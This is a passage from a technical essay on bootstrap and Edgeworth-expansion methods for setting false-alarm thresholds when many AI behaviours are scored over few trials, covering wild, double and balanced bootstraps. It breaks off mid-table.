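*High-dimensional bootstrap and asymptotic expansion* (Koike, 2026) gives formulas for both cases using the wild bootstrap, which multiplies each score's deviation from the average by a random weight instead of redrawing scores. If the weights are normally distributed, so are the resampled averages, and the threshold is the normal one with an estimated standard deviation. If the weights have an average cube of 1, the resamples keep the skewness of the data, as in ordinary resampling with replacement. Statisticians call methods that keep the skewness third-moment matching.

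The table lists these formulas beside the one for a known standard deviation. The last column includes only the skewness term. It is for 40 trials of a continuous score with a skewness of 1, so γ is 0.16.

| Threshold | Approximate false-alarm rate | Rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation fixed by the null | α + γ(z² − 1)φ(z)/6 | 5.5% |
| Normal, standard deviation estimated | α − γ(2z² + 1)φ(z)/6 | 3.3% |
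| Plain bootstrap, third moment matched | α − γz²φ(z)/2 | 2.8% |

The last two rows can be compared by writing z²/2 as 3z²/6. The bootstrap error is larger when 3z² exceeds 2z² + 1, which is when |z| exceeds 1. It is 27% larger at the 5% level and 43% larger at the Bonferroni level for 60 behaviours.

The plain bootstrap reproduces the skewness of the average and so raises the threshold by γ(z² − 1)/6, the Cornish–Fisher correction. This would be right if the standard deviation were known, but the bootstrap estimates it from the data, so the comparison is equivalent to a t test, which needs a lower threshold. The correction therefore adds to the existing error, and in units of γ/6 the total is (2z² + 1) + (z² − 1) = 3z². The sycophancy column had an error in the same direction, with a plain bootstrap p-value of 0.21 where the exact value was 0.14.

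Liu and Singh (1987) had already studied this behaviour in *On a Partial Correction by the Bootstrap*. For statistics that are not standardised, the bootstrap corrects only part of the 1/√n term. The comparison can differ for the largest of many statistics, where Koike found that matching the third moment often helps.

### What bootstrapping a pivot cancels

Dividing by the standard error in every resample solves the problem. Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, shows why by writing out the expansion of the statistic and that of its bootstrap version and subtracting one from the other. For the t statistic, the two expansions are

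true distribution: Φ(x) + κ(2x² + 1)φ(x)/(6√n) + terms of order 1/n

bootstrap distribution: Φ(x) + κ̂(2x² + 1)φ(x)/(6√n) + terms of order 1/n

where κ̂ is the skewness of the observed scores. The first terms are identical and cancel, because the limiting distribution of a pivot doesn't depend on the data. Subtracting the second terms leaves (κ − κ̂)(2x² + 1)φ(x)/(6√n). The estimate κ̂ typically differs from κ by an amount of order one over √n, and the formula divides that difference by another √n. The error is therefore of order 1/n. Terms already of order 1/n nearly cancel in the same way.

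If the statistic is not divided by a standard error, the first terms of the true and bootstrap expansions are Φ(x/σ) and Φ(x/σ̂), where σ is the true standard deviation and σ̂ is its estimate. These terms differ by order 1/√n, so the bootstrap's error is of the same order as the bell curve's.

These expansions compare two distributions at a fixed x, whereas a bootstrap threshold varies with the data. Horowitz notes that the false-alarm rate needs a longer argument, which gives an error of order 1/n for a one-sided test. The derivation also assumes Cramér's condition, which holds for scores with a continuous distribution but not for pass/fail scores. The jumps in the distribution of a failure count add another error term.

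### What a second layer cancels

The double bootstrap achieves a similar cancellation without a standard error. It works on the false-alarm rate of the plain bootstrap test, which the table gives as

α − κz²φ(z)/(2√n) + terms of order 1/n

The second layer measures the same rate on samples drawn from the observed scores. Their skewness is κ̂, so the measured rate is

α − κ̂z²φ(z)/(2√n) + terms of order 1/n

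The difference is again (κ − κ̂)/√n times a factor that doesn't depend on n. The true rate at the adjusted level α′ is therefore 5%, with an error of order 1/n. Koike uses this reasoning to prove that a double wild bootstrap is accurate for the largest of many statistics, because the false-alarm rates at the two levels have the same expansion with high probability.

In the example with 40 trials and a skewness of 1, the plain bootstrap has a false-alarm rate of 2.8% at a nominal 5%. An evaluator who knew the skewness would correct this by using an adjusted level of 7.3%. If the observed scores have a skewness of only 0.8, the second layer gives an adjusted level of 6.9%, and the true rate is 4.5%. A skewness estimate that is a fifth too low therefore leaves about a fifth of the original error. The remaining error will be larger in many samples, because with 40 scores the sample skewness has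 a standard error of about 0.4 even when the data follow a bell curve.

Hall's *On the Bootstrap and Confidence Intervals* describes the bootstrap as an implicit Edgeworth correction, in which simulation estimates the first term of the expansion. Each further layer of resampling estimates another term. An evaluator could also make the correction algebraically. *Edgeworth Corrected Pivotal Statistics and the Bootstrap* (Abramovitch and Singh, 1985) shows that bootstrapping a pivot after one algebraic correction gives the same order of accuracy as applying the bell curve after two. The algebraic correction takes almost no computation, but the evaluator must derive it separately for each new statistic. Resampling uses the same code for an average, a ratio of failure rates or the worst of 60 results.

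### The orders of error

The table shows how quickly the error in the false-alarm rate shrinks as n grows. An equal-tailed test splits its level equally between the two tails, while a symmetric test applies one threshold to the absolute value of the statistic. "Studentised" means divided by an estimated standard error.

| Source of the threshold | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1) |
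| Plain bootstrap | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1) |
| Studentised bootstrap | n^(−1) | n^(−1) equal-tailed, n^(−2) symmetric |
| Double bootstrap, plain statistic | n^(−1) | n^(−2) |
| Double bootstrap, studentised statistic | n^(−3/2) | n^(−2) equal-tailed, n^(−3) symmetric |

The first three rows follow *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (He, Lam and Yan, 2026). The last two use Chang and Hall, who report that a second bootstrap layer multiplies the order of the error by n^(−1/2) for one-sided intervals and by n^(−1) for two-sided ones. The step-by-step algorithm for prepivoting resamples a t statistic, so it belongs in the last row.

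For a one-sided test, studentising once and adding a second bootstrap layer to the plain statistic leave an error of the same order in the false-alarm rate. Studentising takes less computation whenever the standard error has a formula, as it does for the average of independent scores. In *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, Hall compared seven bootstrap methods and named the studentised bootstrap as one of the two most promising.

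If the standard error has no formula, the evaluator can estimate it by resampling each resample. He et al. proved that one inner resample is enough for the one-sided order in the table and two are enough for the symmetric order, but they recommend three to five because smaller numbers make the intervals wide. They use the inner resamples to scale the statistic. The fast double bootstrap instead uses its single inner resample to correct the threshold, which does not improve the order of the error.

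### How well the expansions describe a few dozen trials

The order of an error describes how fast it shrinks as the number of trials, n, increases. The expansion multiplies each power of n by a constant that depends on the shape of the score distribution, and these constants can be large. At 40 trials, n^(−1/2) is 0.16 and n^(−1) is 0.025, but because of the constants, an error of order n^(−1) is not necessarily six times smaller than one of order n^(−1/2).

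In *Exploring the Bootstrap Discrepancy*, Davidson argues that Edgeworth expansions are poor approximations in finite samples, even for very simple statistics. Davidson simulated 100,000 samples from each of several skewed distributions and computed the t statistic for a test of the mean. The table shows the largest gap between the statistic's true distribution function and each approximation to it.

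| Trials | Skewness of one score | Normal curve | One-term expansion | Two-term expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.042 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 6 | 0.181 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| 50 | 13 | 0.617 | 0.587 | 0.376 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 0.064 | 0.027 | 0.014 |

The expansion works well at a skewness of 2, but at 13 it is nearly useless until there are so many trials that the normal curve is tolerable too. The middle of this range matters most for safety evaluations. A pass/fail score has a skewness of about 4 at a failure rate of 5%, 6 at 2.6% and 13 at 0.6%.

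Davidson also points out that an expansion is not a proper probability distribution. It can fall as x rises, and it can go below 0 or above 1. The 60-behaviour example has this problem. If the evaluator estimates the standard deviation and uses the one-test normal threshold, the skewness term is −7.2 percentage points, which takes the false-alarm rate from the nominal 5% to an impossible −2.2%. The true rate is 1.4%, so the expansion has the direction of the error right but overstates its size.

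The objection extends to the error of the bootstrap itself. For a one-sided test with a studentised bootstrap threshold, Davidson derives the leading error as

φ(z) × z × (1 + 2z²) × (3κ² − 2κ₄)/(12n)

where z is the normal quantile at α (−1.645 for a 5% test) and κ₄ is the excess kurtosis of one score. The formula gives exactly zero for the exponential distribution, because 3κ² equals 2κ₄. In simulations with 20 observations from that distribution, the error reached 1.7 percentage points. With 50 observations, a skewness of 6 and an excess kurtosis of 40, the formula never predicts an error above about 5 points, and the simulated error differed from the prediction by as much as 7.

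The theory can be more accurate for two-sided tests. Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*, derives the 1/n term in the coverage error of the ordinary 95% t interval. For 40 pass/fail trials with a true failure rate of 5%, the formula predicts that the interval will contain the true rate 85% of the time. The exact figure is 87%, so the prediction is close even though pass/fail scores violate the conditions for the expansion. Nearly all the misses come from samples with no failures, where the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. The formula has no term for this, so such close agreement can't be relied on in other cases.

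A ranking of methods based only on the powers of n in their Edgeworth expansions can be wrong. In *The Wild Bootstrap, Tamed at Last*, Davidson and Flachaire (2001) studied wild bootstrap tests in regression and found that the power of n attached to a term is "by no means always the most important determinant" of its size in small samples. They also found that the expansions matched the size of simulated errors poorly but usually gave the right order of magnitude. This partly supports the usual defence of the expansions, which is that they rank methods and that evaluators can find the size of the errors by simulation.

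They mainly compared two choices of random weights. The first, a popular choice proposed by the statistician Enno Mammen, preserves the skewness of the data and has an error of order 1/n. The second gives each score a weight of +1 or −1 with equal probability. It ignores skewness and generally has an error of order 1/√n, but its error was usually smaller in small samples, both in the expansions and in simulations.

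For example, suppose we apply their formulas to the average of 40 scores that have a skewness of 0.5 and the same kurtosis as a normal distribution. An upper-tailed test at the 5% level then has a false-alarm rate of about 4.2% with random signs and 6.2% with Mammen's weights. Mammen's weights become more accurate only above about 80 trials. The full expansion, which includes the constants, predicts this reversal, but the table of orders would rank Mammen's weights as more accurate at every sample size.

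In a small sample, the bootstrap is not always more accurate than the normal curve. Davidson and MacKinnon (2005), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, warn that a large-sample test may happen to be very accurate when n is small, and the bootstrap slightly worse. They also warn that both may perform badly until n is quite large. Owen cites a case from numerical integration, with few independent repetitions, in which plain t intervals had more accurate coverage than two kinds of bootstrap interval.

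An evaluator with 40 trials can therefore use the orders to decide which methods to try, but needs a simulation to choose between them. The evaluator generates thousands of datasets whose scores have a plausible shape and a true average exactly at the tolerance, applies each threshold to them, and counts the false alarms. The simulation should cover several shapes, including some more skewed than the observed scores, because a sample of 40 can easily miss the rare high scores that cause most of the skewness.

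## Thresholds for the worst of many behaviours

The expansions above describe one behaviour at a time. With 60 behaviours, the Bonferroni correction pushes each separate test far into the tail, where approximations are worst. An evaluator can avoid this with a single threshold for the largest of the 60 statistics, which needs only the 5% level. For behaviour j, let

S_j = √n × (average score − tolerance)

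The max statistic is the largest of these values:

T = max(S₁, …, S_d)

The evaluator looks for the value c that T exceeds with probability α when every true average is exactly at its tolerance, and flags each behaviour whose S_j exceeds c. A false alarm happens only if the largest statistic among the behaviours within tolerance exceeds c. Leaving behaviours out of the maximum, or shifting their scores down, can only make large values rarer, so the family-wise error rate is at most α.

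### Correlated behaviours need a lower threshold

The Bonferroni threshold depends on the number of behaviours but not on their correlation. The threshold for the max statistic falls as the behaviours become more correlated, because statistics that rise and fall together have fewer separate chances to be extreme. The table shows this for 60 normally distributed statistics with a standard deviation of 1, the same correlation between every pair, and a family-wise error rate of 5%. The last column is the probability of a false pass for a behaviour whose true average is 3 standard errors above the tolerance.

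| Correlation | Threshold | False pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.14 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 2.93 | 47% |
| 0.8 | 2.55 | 33% |
| 1 | 1.64 | 9% |

Bonferroni gives 3.14 in every row. In their review *High-dimensional Data Bootstrap*, Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2022) work out the extreme case, in which the evaluator sets the threshold as though the statistics were independent but they are perfectly correlated. The family-wise error rate is then about −log(1 − α)/d. For d = 60 behaviours and α = 5%, this is 0.09% instead of 5%, so the threshold is higher than it needs to be and produces more false passes.

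The wild bootstrap estimates the threshold without a model of the correlations:

1. Subtract each behaviour's average from its scores.
2. Draw one random weight for each trial, with mean 0 and variance 1, and multiply all d centred scores from that trial by it.
3. Add up the products for each behaviour, divide by √n, and record the largest of the d results.
4. Repeat many times and take the 1 − α quantile of the recorded maxima.

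In step 2, every behaviour in a trial gets the same weight. If two behaviours tend to fail in the same transcripts, their resampled statistics also tend to be high together, so the recorded maxima reflect the correlation. Sharing weights helps only when a judge scores each transcript on many behaviours. If each behaviour has its own prompts, the correlations are zero and the threshold should be close to Bonferroni's.

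### The bootstrap works with more behaviours than trials

Classical theory keeps d fixed while n grows, so it gives no guarantee with 60 behaviours and 40 trials. *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato, 2012) proved that the wild bootstrap with normally distributed weights still works when d is much larger than n. For bounded scores, the result requires only that (log d)⁷/n tends to zero, with no limit on the correlations.

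One difficulty was that T may have no limiting distribution when d grows with n. They therefore compared T directly with the largest component of a normal vector that has the same covariances. The maximum is not a smooth function, so they replaced it by

(1/β) × log(exp(βS₁) + … + exp(βS_d))

which exceeds the true maximum by at most (log d)/β. They then bounded how much the average of any smooth function of this quantity changes when normal scores replace the real ones. To get back to the true maximum, they needed to know that the normal maximum is unlikely to fall in any one narrow interval. In the version that the 2022 review gives, the probability of falling in an interval of length δ is at most (δ/σ)(√(2 log d) + 2), where σ is the smallest standard deviation. The number of behaviours enters each step only through its logarithm, which is why d can be so large.

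The bootstrap's own error comes mainly from the largest error in any of the estimated covariances, which is a concern at 40 trials. Sixty behaviours have 1,770 pairwise correlations, and an estimate from 40 trials has a standard error of about 0.16 when the true correlation is zero. The worst estimate will typically be wrong by about 0.5.

The original bound on the error shrank only as n^(−1/8), and it took 14 years to reach the rate that holds for a single behaviour:

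| Year | Error, up to logarithms |
|---|---|
| 2012 | n^(−1/8) |
| 2017 | n^(−1/6) |
| 2022 | n^(−1/4) |
| August 2026 | n^(−1/3) |
| November 2026 | n^(−1/2) |

All five rates hold without restrictions on the correlations. Statisticians at different times conjectured that n^(−1/6) or n^(−1/4) was the best possible. *Cubic-Root Gaussian Approximation under Unrestricted Covariance* (Gao and Zhang, 2026) obtained the August rate. In November, *Sharp High-Dimensional Gaussian Approximations over Rectangles without Covariance Restrictions* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2026) and *High-Dimensional Gaussian and Bootstrap Approximation* (Lopes and Masini, 2026) reached n^(−1/2). Both results require scores with light tails. Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026) also show that no rate faster than n^(−1/4) can be guaranteed if the scores are known only to have a finite fourth moment.

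Earlier work had reached n^(−1/2) under stronger assumptions. One common assumption is that no weighted combination of behaviours is nearly constant. Lopes, Lin and Müller (2018), in *Bootstrapping Max Statistics in High Dimensions*, assumed instead that the standard deviations decay. Sorted from largest to smallest, they must fall at least as fast as some negative power of their rank. The resulting bound comes arbitrarily close to n^(−1/2) and does not depend on d. Pass/fail evaluations may well have this pattern, since a behaviour that almost never occurs has almost no variance. But a bound of order n^(−1/2), which the normal curve already achieves for one behaviour, allows an error of several percentage points at a few hundred trials. A threshold has to account for skewness to do better.

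### Standard errors no longer give a pivot

For a single behaviour, bootstrapping the t statistic reduces the error to order 1/n because t is nearly a pivot. The equivalent for d behaviours is to multiply the vector of statistics by the inverse square root of their estimated covariance matrix, which removes the correlations as well as the variances. This is impossible when d ≥ n, because the covariance matrix estimated from n centred trials has rank at most n − 1. With 60 behaviours and 40 trials, at least 21 independent weighted combinations of behaviours do not vary in the sample, and standardising them would mean dividing by zero.

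An evaluator can still divide each S_j by its standard error. Chernozhukov and colleagues show in the review that the bootstrap threshold remains valid in large samples after this step. But the largest of 60 t statistics isn't a pivot, because its distribution still depends on the correlations among them, so the 1/n accuracy does not apply.

Dividing by estimated standard errors can also make the normal approximation unreliable. Su and Zhao (2026), in *Sharp High-Dimensional Self-Normalized Central Limit Theorems*, studied statistics that divide the sum of a behaviour's scores by the square root of the sum of their squares, assuming only a bound on the third moments. If the correlations can be arbitrary, the normal approximation is reliable across all such distributions only when d grows more slowly than √n. If every correlation stays below 1 by a fixed margin, it is enough that log d grows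 more slowly than n^(1/3).

The failure comes from rare, huge scores. When one score dwarfs the rest, the numerator and denominator are nearly equal, so the ratio is close to 1. Among many behaviours, at least one is likely to contain such a score, so the maximum is nearly always about 1 or more. However, if the behaviours are almost perfectly correlated, the normal approximation puts the maximum below 1 about 84% of the time. In this example, the approximation fails at thresholds near 1, well below those for a 5% error rate. Scores on a fixed scale from 1 to 10 are also less prone to this failure, unless high scores are very rare.

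As a compromise, Lopes and colleagues suggest dividing by the standard deviation raised to a power slightly below 1. This puts the behaviours on nearly the same scale while keeping enough of the decay in their variances for the faster rate.

### Koike's expansion for the maximum

Koike (2024, revised March 2026) set out to explain why weights that preserve skewness were clearly more accurate than normal weights in simulations of the maximum, even though they do worse for a single behaviour. The improved rates could not explain this because they also applied to normal weights.

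Let m be the average cube of the random weights, which is 0 for normal weights and 1 for weights that preserve skewness. Koike's expansion of the family-wise error rate, when all behaviours are at their tolerances, can be written as

α + (1 − m)A − R

A is how much skewness raises the probability that T exceeds the normal threshold. R arises because the evaluator estimates the variances and covariances from the same scores that determine T. Both are of order 1/√n. For one behaviour, A and R partly cancel if the weights are normal, but all of R remains if the weights have m = 1.

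With many behaviours, R becomes smaller relative to A, so removing A is the right thing to do. The common threshold depends on the variances of all the behaviours, so unusually high scores on one of them hardly move it. Koike's bound on R shrinks by a further factor of √d, up to logarithms, while A grows in proportion to (log d)^(3/2).

Koike proved that weights with m = 1 are second-order accurate, with an error of order 1/n up to logarithms, under three main conditions. There must be at least as many behaviours as trials, every behaviour must have the same variance, and the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix must stay bounded as d grows. The last condition rules out any influence that moves all the behaviours together. Koike calls the result a "blessing of dimensionality" because the same weights lack this accuracy for a single behaviour.

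Evaluation data may easily violate the eigenvalue condition. A judge model that grows harsher on every dimension as transcripts get longer would create a common factor, and so would a model that sometimes goes wrong in many ways at once. Koike analysed scores of the form

√r × U + √(1 − r) × V_j

where U is shared by all the behaviours, V_j belongs to behaviour j, and r is the correlation between any two behaviours. The largest eigenvalue is then 1 + (d − 1)r, which is 12.8 for 60 behaviours with a correlation of only 0.2. When d is large, the random variation in T comes mainly from U, and the problem is again much like that of a single behaviour. The error of the skewness-preserving weights returns to order 1/√n. If the V_j are symmetric, these weights are also less accurate than normal weights at the usual significance levels.

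The double wild bootstrap avoids this dependence on the type of correlation. It multiplies the centred scores by one set of weights, centres the results, and multiplies them by a second set. Both sets of weights have an average cube of 1. The evaluator then adjusts the level as in ordinary prepivoting. Koike proved that this method is second-order accurate with or without a common factor and with equal or unequal variances.

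The covariance matrix must still be invertible. The bound is inversely proportional to the square of the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, so it gets worse as the matrix approaches singularity. Suppose two of the behaviours are "sycophancy" and "flattery", and the judge's scores for them have a correlation of 0.99 and a variance of 1. The smallest eigenvalue is then at most 0.01, which multiplies the bound by at least 10,000. Merging near-duplicate behaviours before the analysis would remove the problem.

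The proofs also require the scores to have a Stein kernel, a function τ for which the average of (X − μ)g(X) equals the average of τ(X)g′(X) for every smooth function g, where X is a score and μ is its mean. For a normal distribution, τ is the variance. Many other continuous distributions also have a well-behaved τ, but pass/fail scores and whole-number grades have none.

### Simulations with 400 behaviours

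Koike simulated 400 behaviours with 200 or 400 trials each and counted how often T exceeded the estimated threshold at a nominal level of 10%. Each setting had 20,000 repetitions, so the percentages have a standard error of about 0.2 points. Koike generated exponentially distributed scores, which have a skewness of 2, from normal variables with one of two correlation patterns. In the decaying pattern, behaviours j and k have correlation r^|j−k|, so only close neighbours are related. In the common pattern, every pair has correlation r.

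The simulation compared four kinds of weight: normal weights, random signs, Mammen's weights and beta weights. Mammen's weights take only two values (1.62 with probability 0.28 and −0.62 otherwise), so Koike's theorems do not cover them. The beta weights are a continuous alternative with the same first three moments as Mammen's and nearly all their probability close to two points. The double bootstrap used beta weights at both levels, with 499 and 99 resamples.

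| Correlation | Trials | Resampling with replacement | Normal | Random signs | Mammen | Beta | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying, 0.2 | 200 | 6.5% | 14.6% | 19.5% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Decaying, 0.2 | 400 | 7.4% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 9.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| Decaying, 0.8 | 200 | 6.9% | 13.9% | 17.7% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| Decaying, 0.8 | 400 | 7.9% | 13.5% | 15.5% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 10.4% |
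| Common, 0.2 | 200 | 6.1% | 12.4% | 15.5% | 8.0% | 7.8% | 11.4% |
| Common, 0.2 | 400 | 7.2% | 12.2% | 14.0% | 8.3% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
| Common, 0.8 | 200 | 7.1% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 7.2% | 7.1% | 10.1% |
| Common, 0.8 | 400 | 8.0% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 8.1% | 8.0% | 10.2% |

The results mostly follow the theory. With decaying correlation, normal weights cause too many false alarms and beta weights come close to the target. With a strong common factor, normal weights come closer to the target, with a false alarm rate of 9.0% at 200 trials compared with 7.1% for beta weights. The double bootstrap is the most accurate method in every setting with 400 trials. With 200 trials, it is the most accurate under a common factor, but beta weights are slightly better under decaying correlation.

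The expansion is much less reliable as a guide to the size of the errors. For normal weights and uncorrelated behaviours of equal variance, Koike's limiting formula for the excess false-alarm rate is

(√2/3) × κ × (−log(1 − α)) × √((log d)³/n)

where κ is the skewness of one score. For 400 behaviours and a skewness of 2, this predicts an excess of 10.3 percentage points at 200 trials and 7.3 at 400. The nearest simulated setting, with a decaying correlation of 0.2, had excesses of 4.6 and 3.5. The formula gets the direction right and overstates the size by a factor of two or more.

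Resampling with replacement gave between 6.1% and 8.0%. It also preserves skewness, but Koike had no valid expansion for it when d is large, so this shortfall neither follows from the theory nor contradicts it.

Koike also ran the simulation with symmetric scores that had roughly the same kurtosis. Random signs, the worst choice for skewed scores, were nearly perfect here, with rates from 9.6% to 10.3%. The double bootstrap ranged from 10.3% to 11.4%. Random signs are a good choice when an evaluator has reason to expect symmetry, for instance in differences between two similar models, but failure rates and severity grades are rarely symmetric.

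### Allowing for a few false alarms

An evaluator who can review a few flagged behaviours by hand may not mind a single false alarm. The k-th largest statistic then gives a better threshold than the maximum. It exceeds a value c exactly when at least k of the statistics do, so using its 1 − α quantile as the threshold limits the probability of k or more false alarms to α. For 60 independent, normally distributed statistics and k = 2, the threshold falls from 3.14 to 2.52. A behaviour 3 standard errors above tolerance then goes unflagged 32% of the time instead of 55%, but the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 30%. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proved that a wild bootstrap with normal weights provides this control in high dimensions, and calls it k-FWER control.

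*High Dimensional Bootstrap and Asymptotic Expansion for the k-th Largest Coordinate* (Feng, April 2026) extends Koike's expansion to this statistic. Feng writes the probability that at least k behaviours exceed the threshold as a sum over small groups of behaviours and applies an Edgeworth expansion to each group. The sum is manageable only if large groups seldom exceed the threshold together, so Feng assumes that the largest correlation between any two behaviours, multiplied by log d, tends to zero. Under this condition, both skewness-preserving weights and the double wild bootstrap are second-order accurate.

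This restriction is severe for evaluation data. With 60 behaviours, log d is 4.1, so keeping the product below 0.1 would require every correlation to be below about 0.024. An evaluator with 40 trials could not check this, because each estimated correlation would have a standard error of 0.16.

Feng's alternative assumption is that the behaviours form a sequence and their dependence fades exponentially with distance, as in the decaying pattern. Close neighbours can then be strongly correlated, but the error bound has an extra term that shrinks only as d grows. When neighbours have a correlation of 0.2, Feng's sufficient condition for this term to be of order 1/n is that d grows faster than n⁸. For 40 trials, n⁸ is more than 6 trillion. Behaviours in an evaluation also have no natural order to determine which ones are neighbours.

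Feng repeated Koike's simulation design for k = 2, 5 and 10. The table gives the results for skewed scores with a decaying correlation of 0.2, and its first row gives Koike's figures for the maximum. The nominal level is again 10%.

| k | Normal, n = 200 | Normal, n = 400 | Beta, n = 200 | Beta, n = 400 | Double, n = 200 | Double, n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6% | 13.5% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 11.7% | 10.1% |
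| 2 | 15.2% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 11.5% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 15.1% | 15.1% | 8.5% | 8.8% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 14.2% | 14.6% | 7.8% | 9.0% | 11.7% | 11.3% |

Koike and Feng interpret similar results differently. Koike emphasises that the double bootstrap beats every other method at 400 trials and expects its advantage to grow with n. Feng considers Mammen and beta weights "the most reliable choices" when the error rate must be controlled across varied conditions, because the double bootstrap has a "persistent liberal bias". The double bootstrap's error rate exceeded 10% in 45 of Feng's 48 combinations of k, correlation, sample size and skewness, with a maximum of 12.4%. With beta weights, the rate exceeded 10% in only four combinations, and never by more than 0.3 percentage points.

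In Feng's 24 settings with skewed scores, the double bootstrap nevertheless missed the target by less on average, 0.7 percentage points compared with 1.7 for beta weights. So the disagreement is mainly about which direction of error is worse. An evaluator who has promised a maximum false-alarm rate should prefer beta weights, but one who worries more about false passes has reason to accept the double bootstrap's small excess of false alarms.

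The choice makes little practical difference at these sample sizes. If the 400 statistics were independent and normal, thresholds with family-wise error rates of 9.1% and 11.7% would be only about 0.07 standard errors apart. A behaviour 3.5 standard errors above tolerance would pass about 50% of the time with the first threshold and 47% with the second.

### What the bound gives for 60 behaviours and 40 trials

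Apart from constants and factors that depend on the covariance matrix, Koike's bound on the error of the double wild bootstrap is

(log(dn))³ × log(n) / n

For 60 behaviours and 40 trials, dn is 2,400 and log(dn) is 7.78. Cubing this gives 471, and multiplying by log 40 (3.69) and dividing by 40 gives about 43. An error in a probability can't be larger than 1, so the bound is uninformative. The theorem also assumes that (log d)³ is at most n. For 60 behaviours (log d)³ is 69, so the theorem does not apply with 40 trials.

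| Behaviours | Trials | Bound before constants |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 43 |
| 400 | 200 | 38 |
| 400 | 400 | 26 |
| 60 | 4,100 | 3.9 |
| 60 | 31,000 | 1.0 |

The expression would be at least 1 even for an audit as large as Anthropic's, with about 4,100 sessions and 60 metrics. For 60 behaviours with unit variances, the covariance factors multiply the bound by about 0.7 if the behaviours are independent and by about 300 if every pair has a correlation of 0.8.

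The method can be accurate even when the bound is this large. For Koike's simulations with 200 trials, the bound is 38, but the double bootstrap missed its target by at most 1.7 percentage points.

The case for using the double bootstrap with a few dozen trials therefore rests on simulation, and neither Koike nor Feng simulated fewer than 200 trials. They also used only the 10% level and a skewness of 2 or 0. If the error were proportional to 1/n, the largest excesses that Koike found at 200 trials, 1.4 and 1.7 percentage points, would become 7 to 9 points at 40, making the family-wise error rate around 18% instead of 10%. This extrapolation is crude, because terms that are negligible at 200 trials may matter at 40, and having 60 behaviours instead of 400 may reduce the error.

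An evaluator can replace the extrapolation with the same kind of simulation check as for a single behaviour, but simulate the whole table of 60 columns and 40 rows, with correlations like those in the real scores. Running 2,000 simulated evaluations with 499 and 99 resamples takes a few hours on a laptop.

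## Giving each behaviour an equal share of the error and naming the failures

A single threshold for the largest statistic limits the chance of any false alarm, but it doesn't divide that chance evenly among the behaviours. A behaviour with noisy scores can account for nearly all of it.

### One noisy behaviour and one steady one

Suppose a judge model grades two unrelated behaviours from 0 to 10, with 40 trials each. The grades have a standard deviation of 2 points for the noisy behaviour and 0.5 for the steady one. Both true averages are exactly at tolerance, and the observed averages follow a bell curve. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, the evaluator sets a single threshold for both behaviours at 0.52 points above tolerance. That threshold is 1.64 standard errors above tolerance for the noisy behaviour but 6.6 for the steady one.

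The table compares this threshold with a pair of thresholds that split the 5% evenly. The last column is for a behaviour whose true average is 3 standard errors above tolerance.

| Rule | Behaviour | Points above tolerance | False alarm | False pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | Noisy | 0.52 | 5.0% | 9% |
| Common threshold | Steady | 0.52 | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| Equal shares | Noisy | 0.62 | 2.5% | 15% |
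| Equal shares | Steady | 0.15 | 2.5% | 15% |

The common threshold can also lead to contradictory decisions. The evaluator flags the noisy behaviour when its average is 0.55 points above tolerance, with a p-value of 0.04, but clears the steady behaviour when its average is 0.40 points above, with a p-value of about 0.0000002. Romano and Wolf (2010) warn about such inconsistencies in *Balanced Control of Generalized Error Rates*.

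Differences in noise this large are easy to get in pass/fail evaluations. A behaviour with a true failure rate of 20% has four times the standard deviation of one with a rate of 1%. A common threshold makes sense if an excess of half a point matters equally for every behaviour and smaller excesses don't matter, but then the evaluator should have set the tolerances half a point higher.

### Beran's balanced threshold

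Beran published a remedy in 1988, in the article directly before the one on prepivoting tests. It replaces each behaviour's statistic with the fraction of that behaviour's own bootstrap distribution at or below it, then takes the maximum. The statistics are then on the same scale, so a value of 0.99 is equally surprising for every behaviour.

Romano and Wolf describe how to do this with a single set of resamples. For one-sided tests against a tolerance, the steps are:

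1. Draw B resamples of the trials. For each resample and each behaviour, record the resampled average minus the observed average.
2. Replace each recorded deviation with the share of that behaviour's B deviations that are no larger.
3. Find the largest of the d shares in each resample.
4. Let γ be the 1 − α quantile of these B maxima.
5. Flag a behaviour if more than a share γ of its recorded deviations are at or below its observed excess over tolerance.

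The last step is the same as flagging every behaviour whose bootstrap p-value is below 1 − γ. With two independent behaviours and α = 5%, this threshold is 2.5%. With 60 independent behaviours it is 0.085%, and if every pair has a correlation of 0.8, it rises to about 0.54%.

The balanced method starts with the same transformation as prepivoting. Prepivoting then draws second-level samples to find out how far the bootstrap p-value is from uniform, while the balanced method treats the p-values as uniform and uses the original resamples to find the distribution of the smallest one. It therefore achieves equal shares and the right overall error rate in large samples, but it doesn't remove the leading error in small ones. Beran later analysed a double iteration of the balanced method, which adds a second layer of resampling and, under regularity conditions, reduces the order of both the imbalance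 between behaviours and the error in the overall rate.

Balancing also brings back the very strict levels that a common threshold avoids. With 60 independent behaviours and 499 resamples, about 11% of the resamples contain the highest deviation of at least one behaviour. Even the strictest rule, which flags a behaviour only if its excess is larger than all 499 of its resampled deviations, therefore has an estimated family-wise error rate above 5%. Using 100,000 resamples solves this and is feasible because there is only one layer of resampling.

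Romano and Wolf tested the method on 40 normally distributed variables with 100 observations each. Half had a standard deviation of 1 and half had 2. They used two-sided tests with a nominal family-wise error rate of 10% and ran each setting 5,000 times. The table gives the results for uncorrelated variables, where a real effect is a true mean of 0.4 instead of 0.

| Method | Any false rejection, no real effects | Effects found out of 10 | Effects found out of 20 |
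|---|---|---|---|
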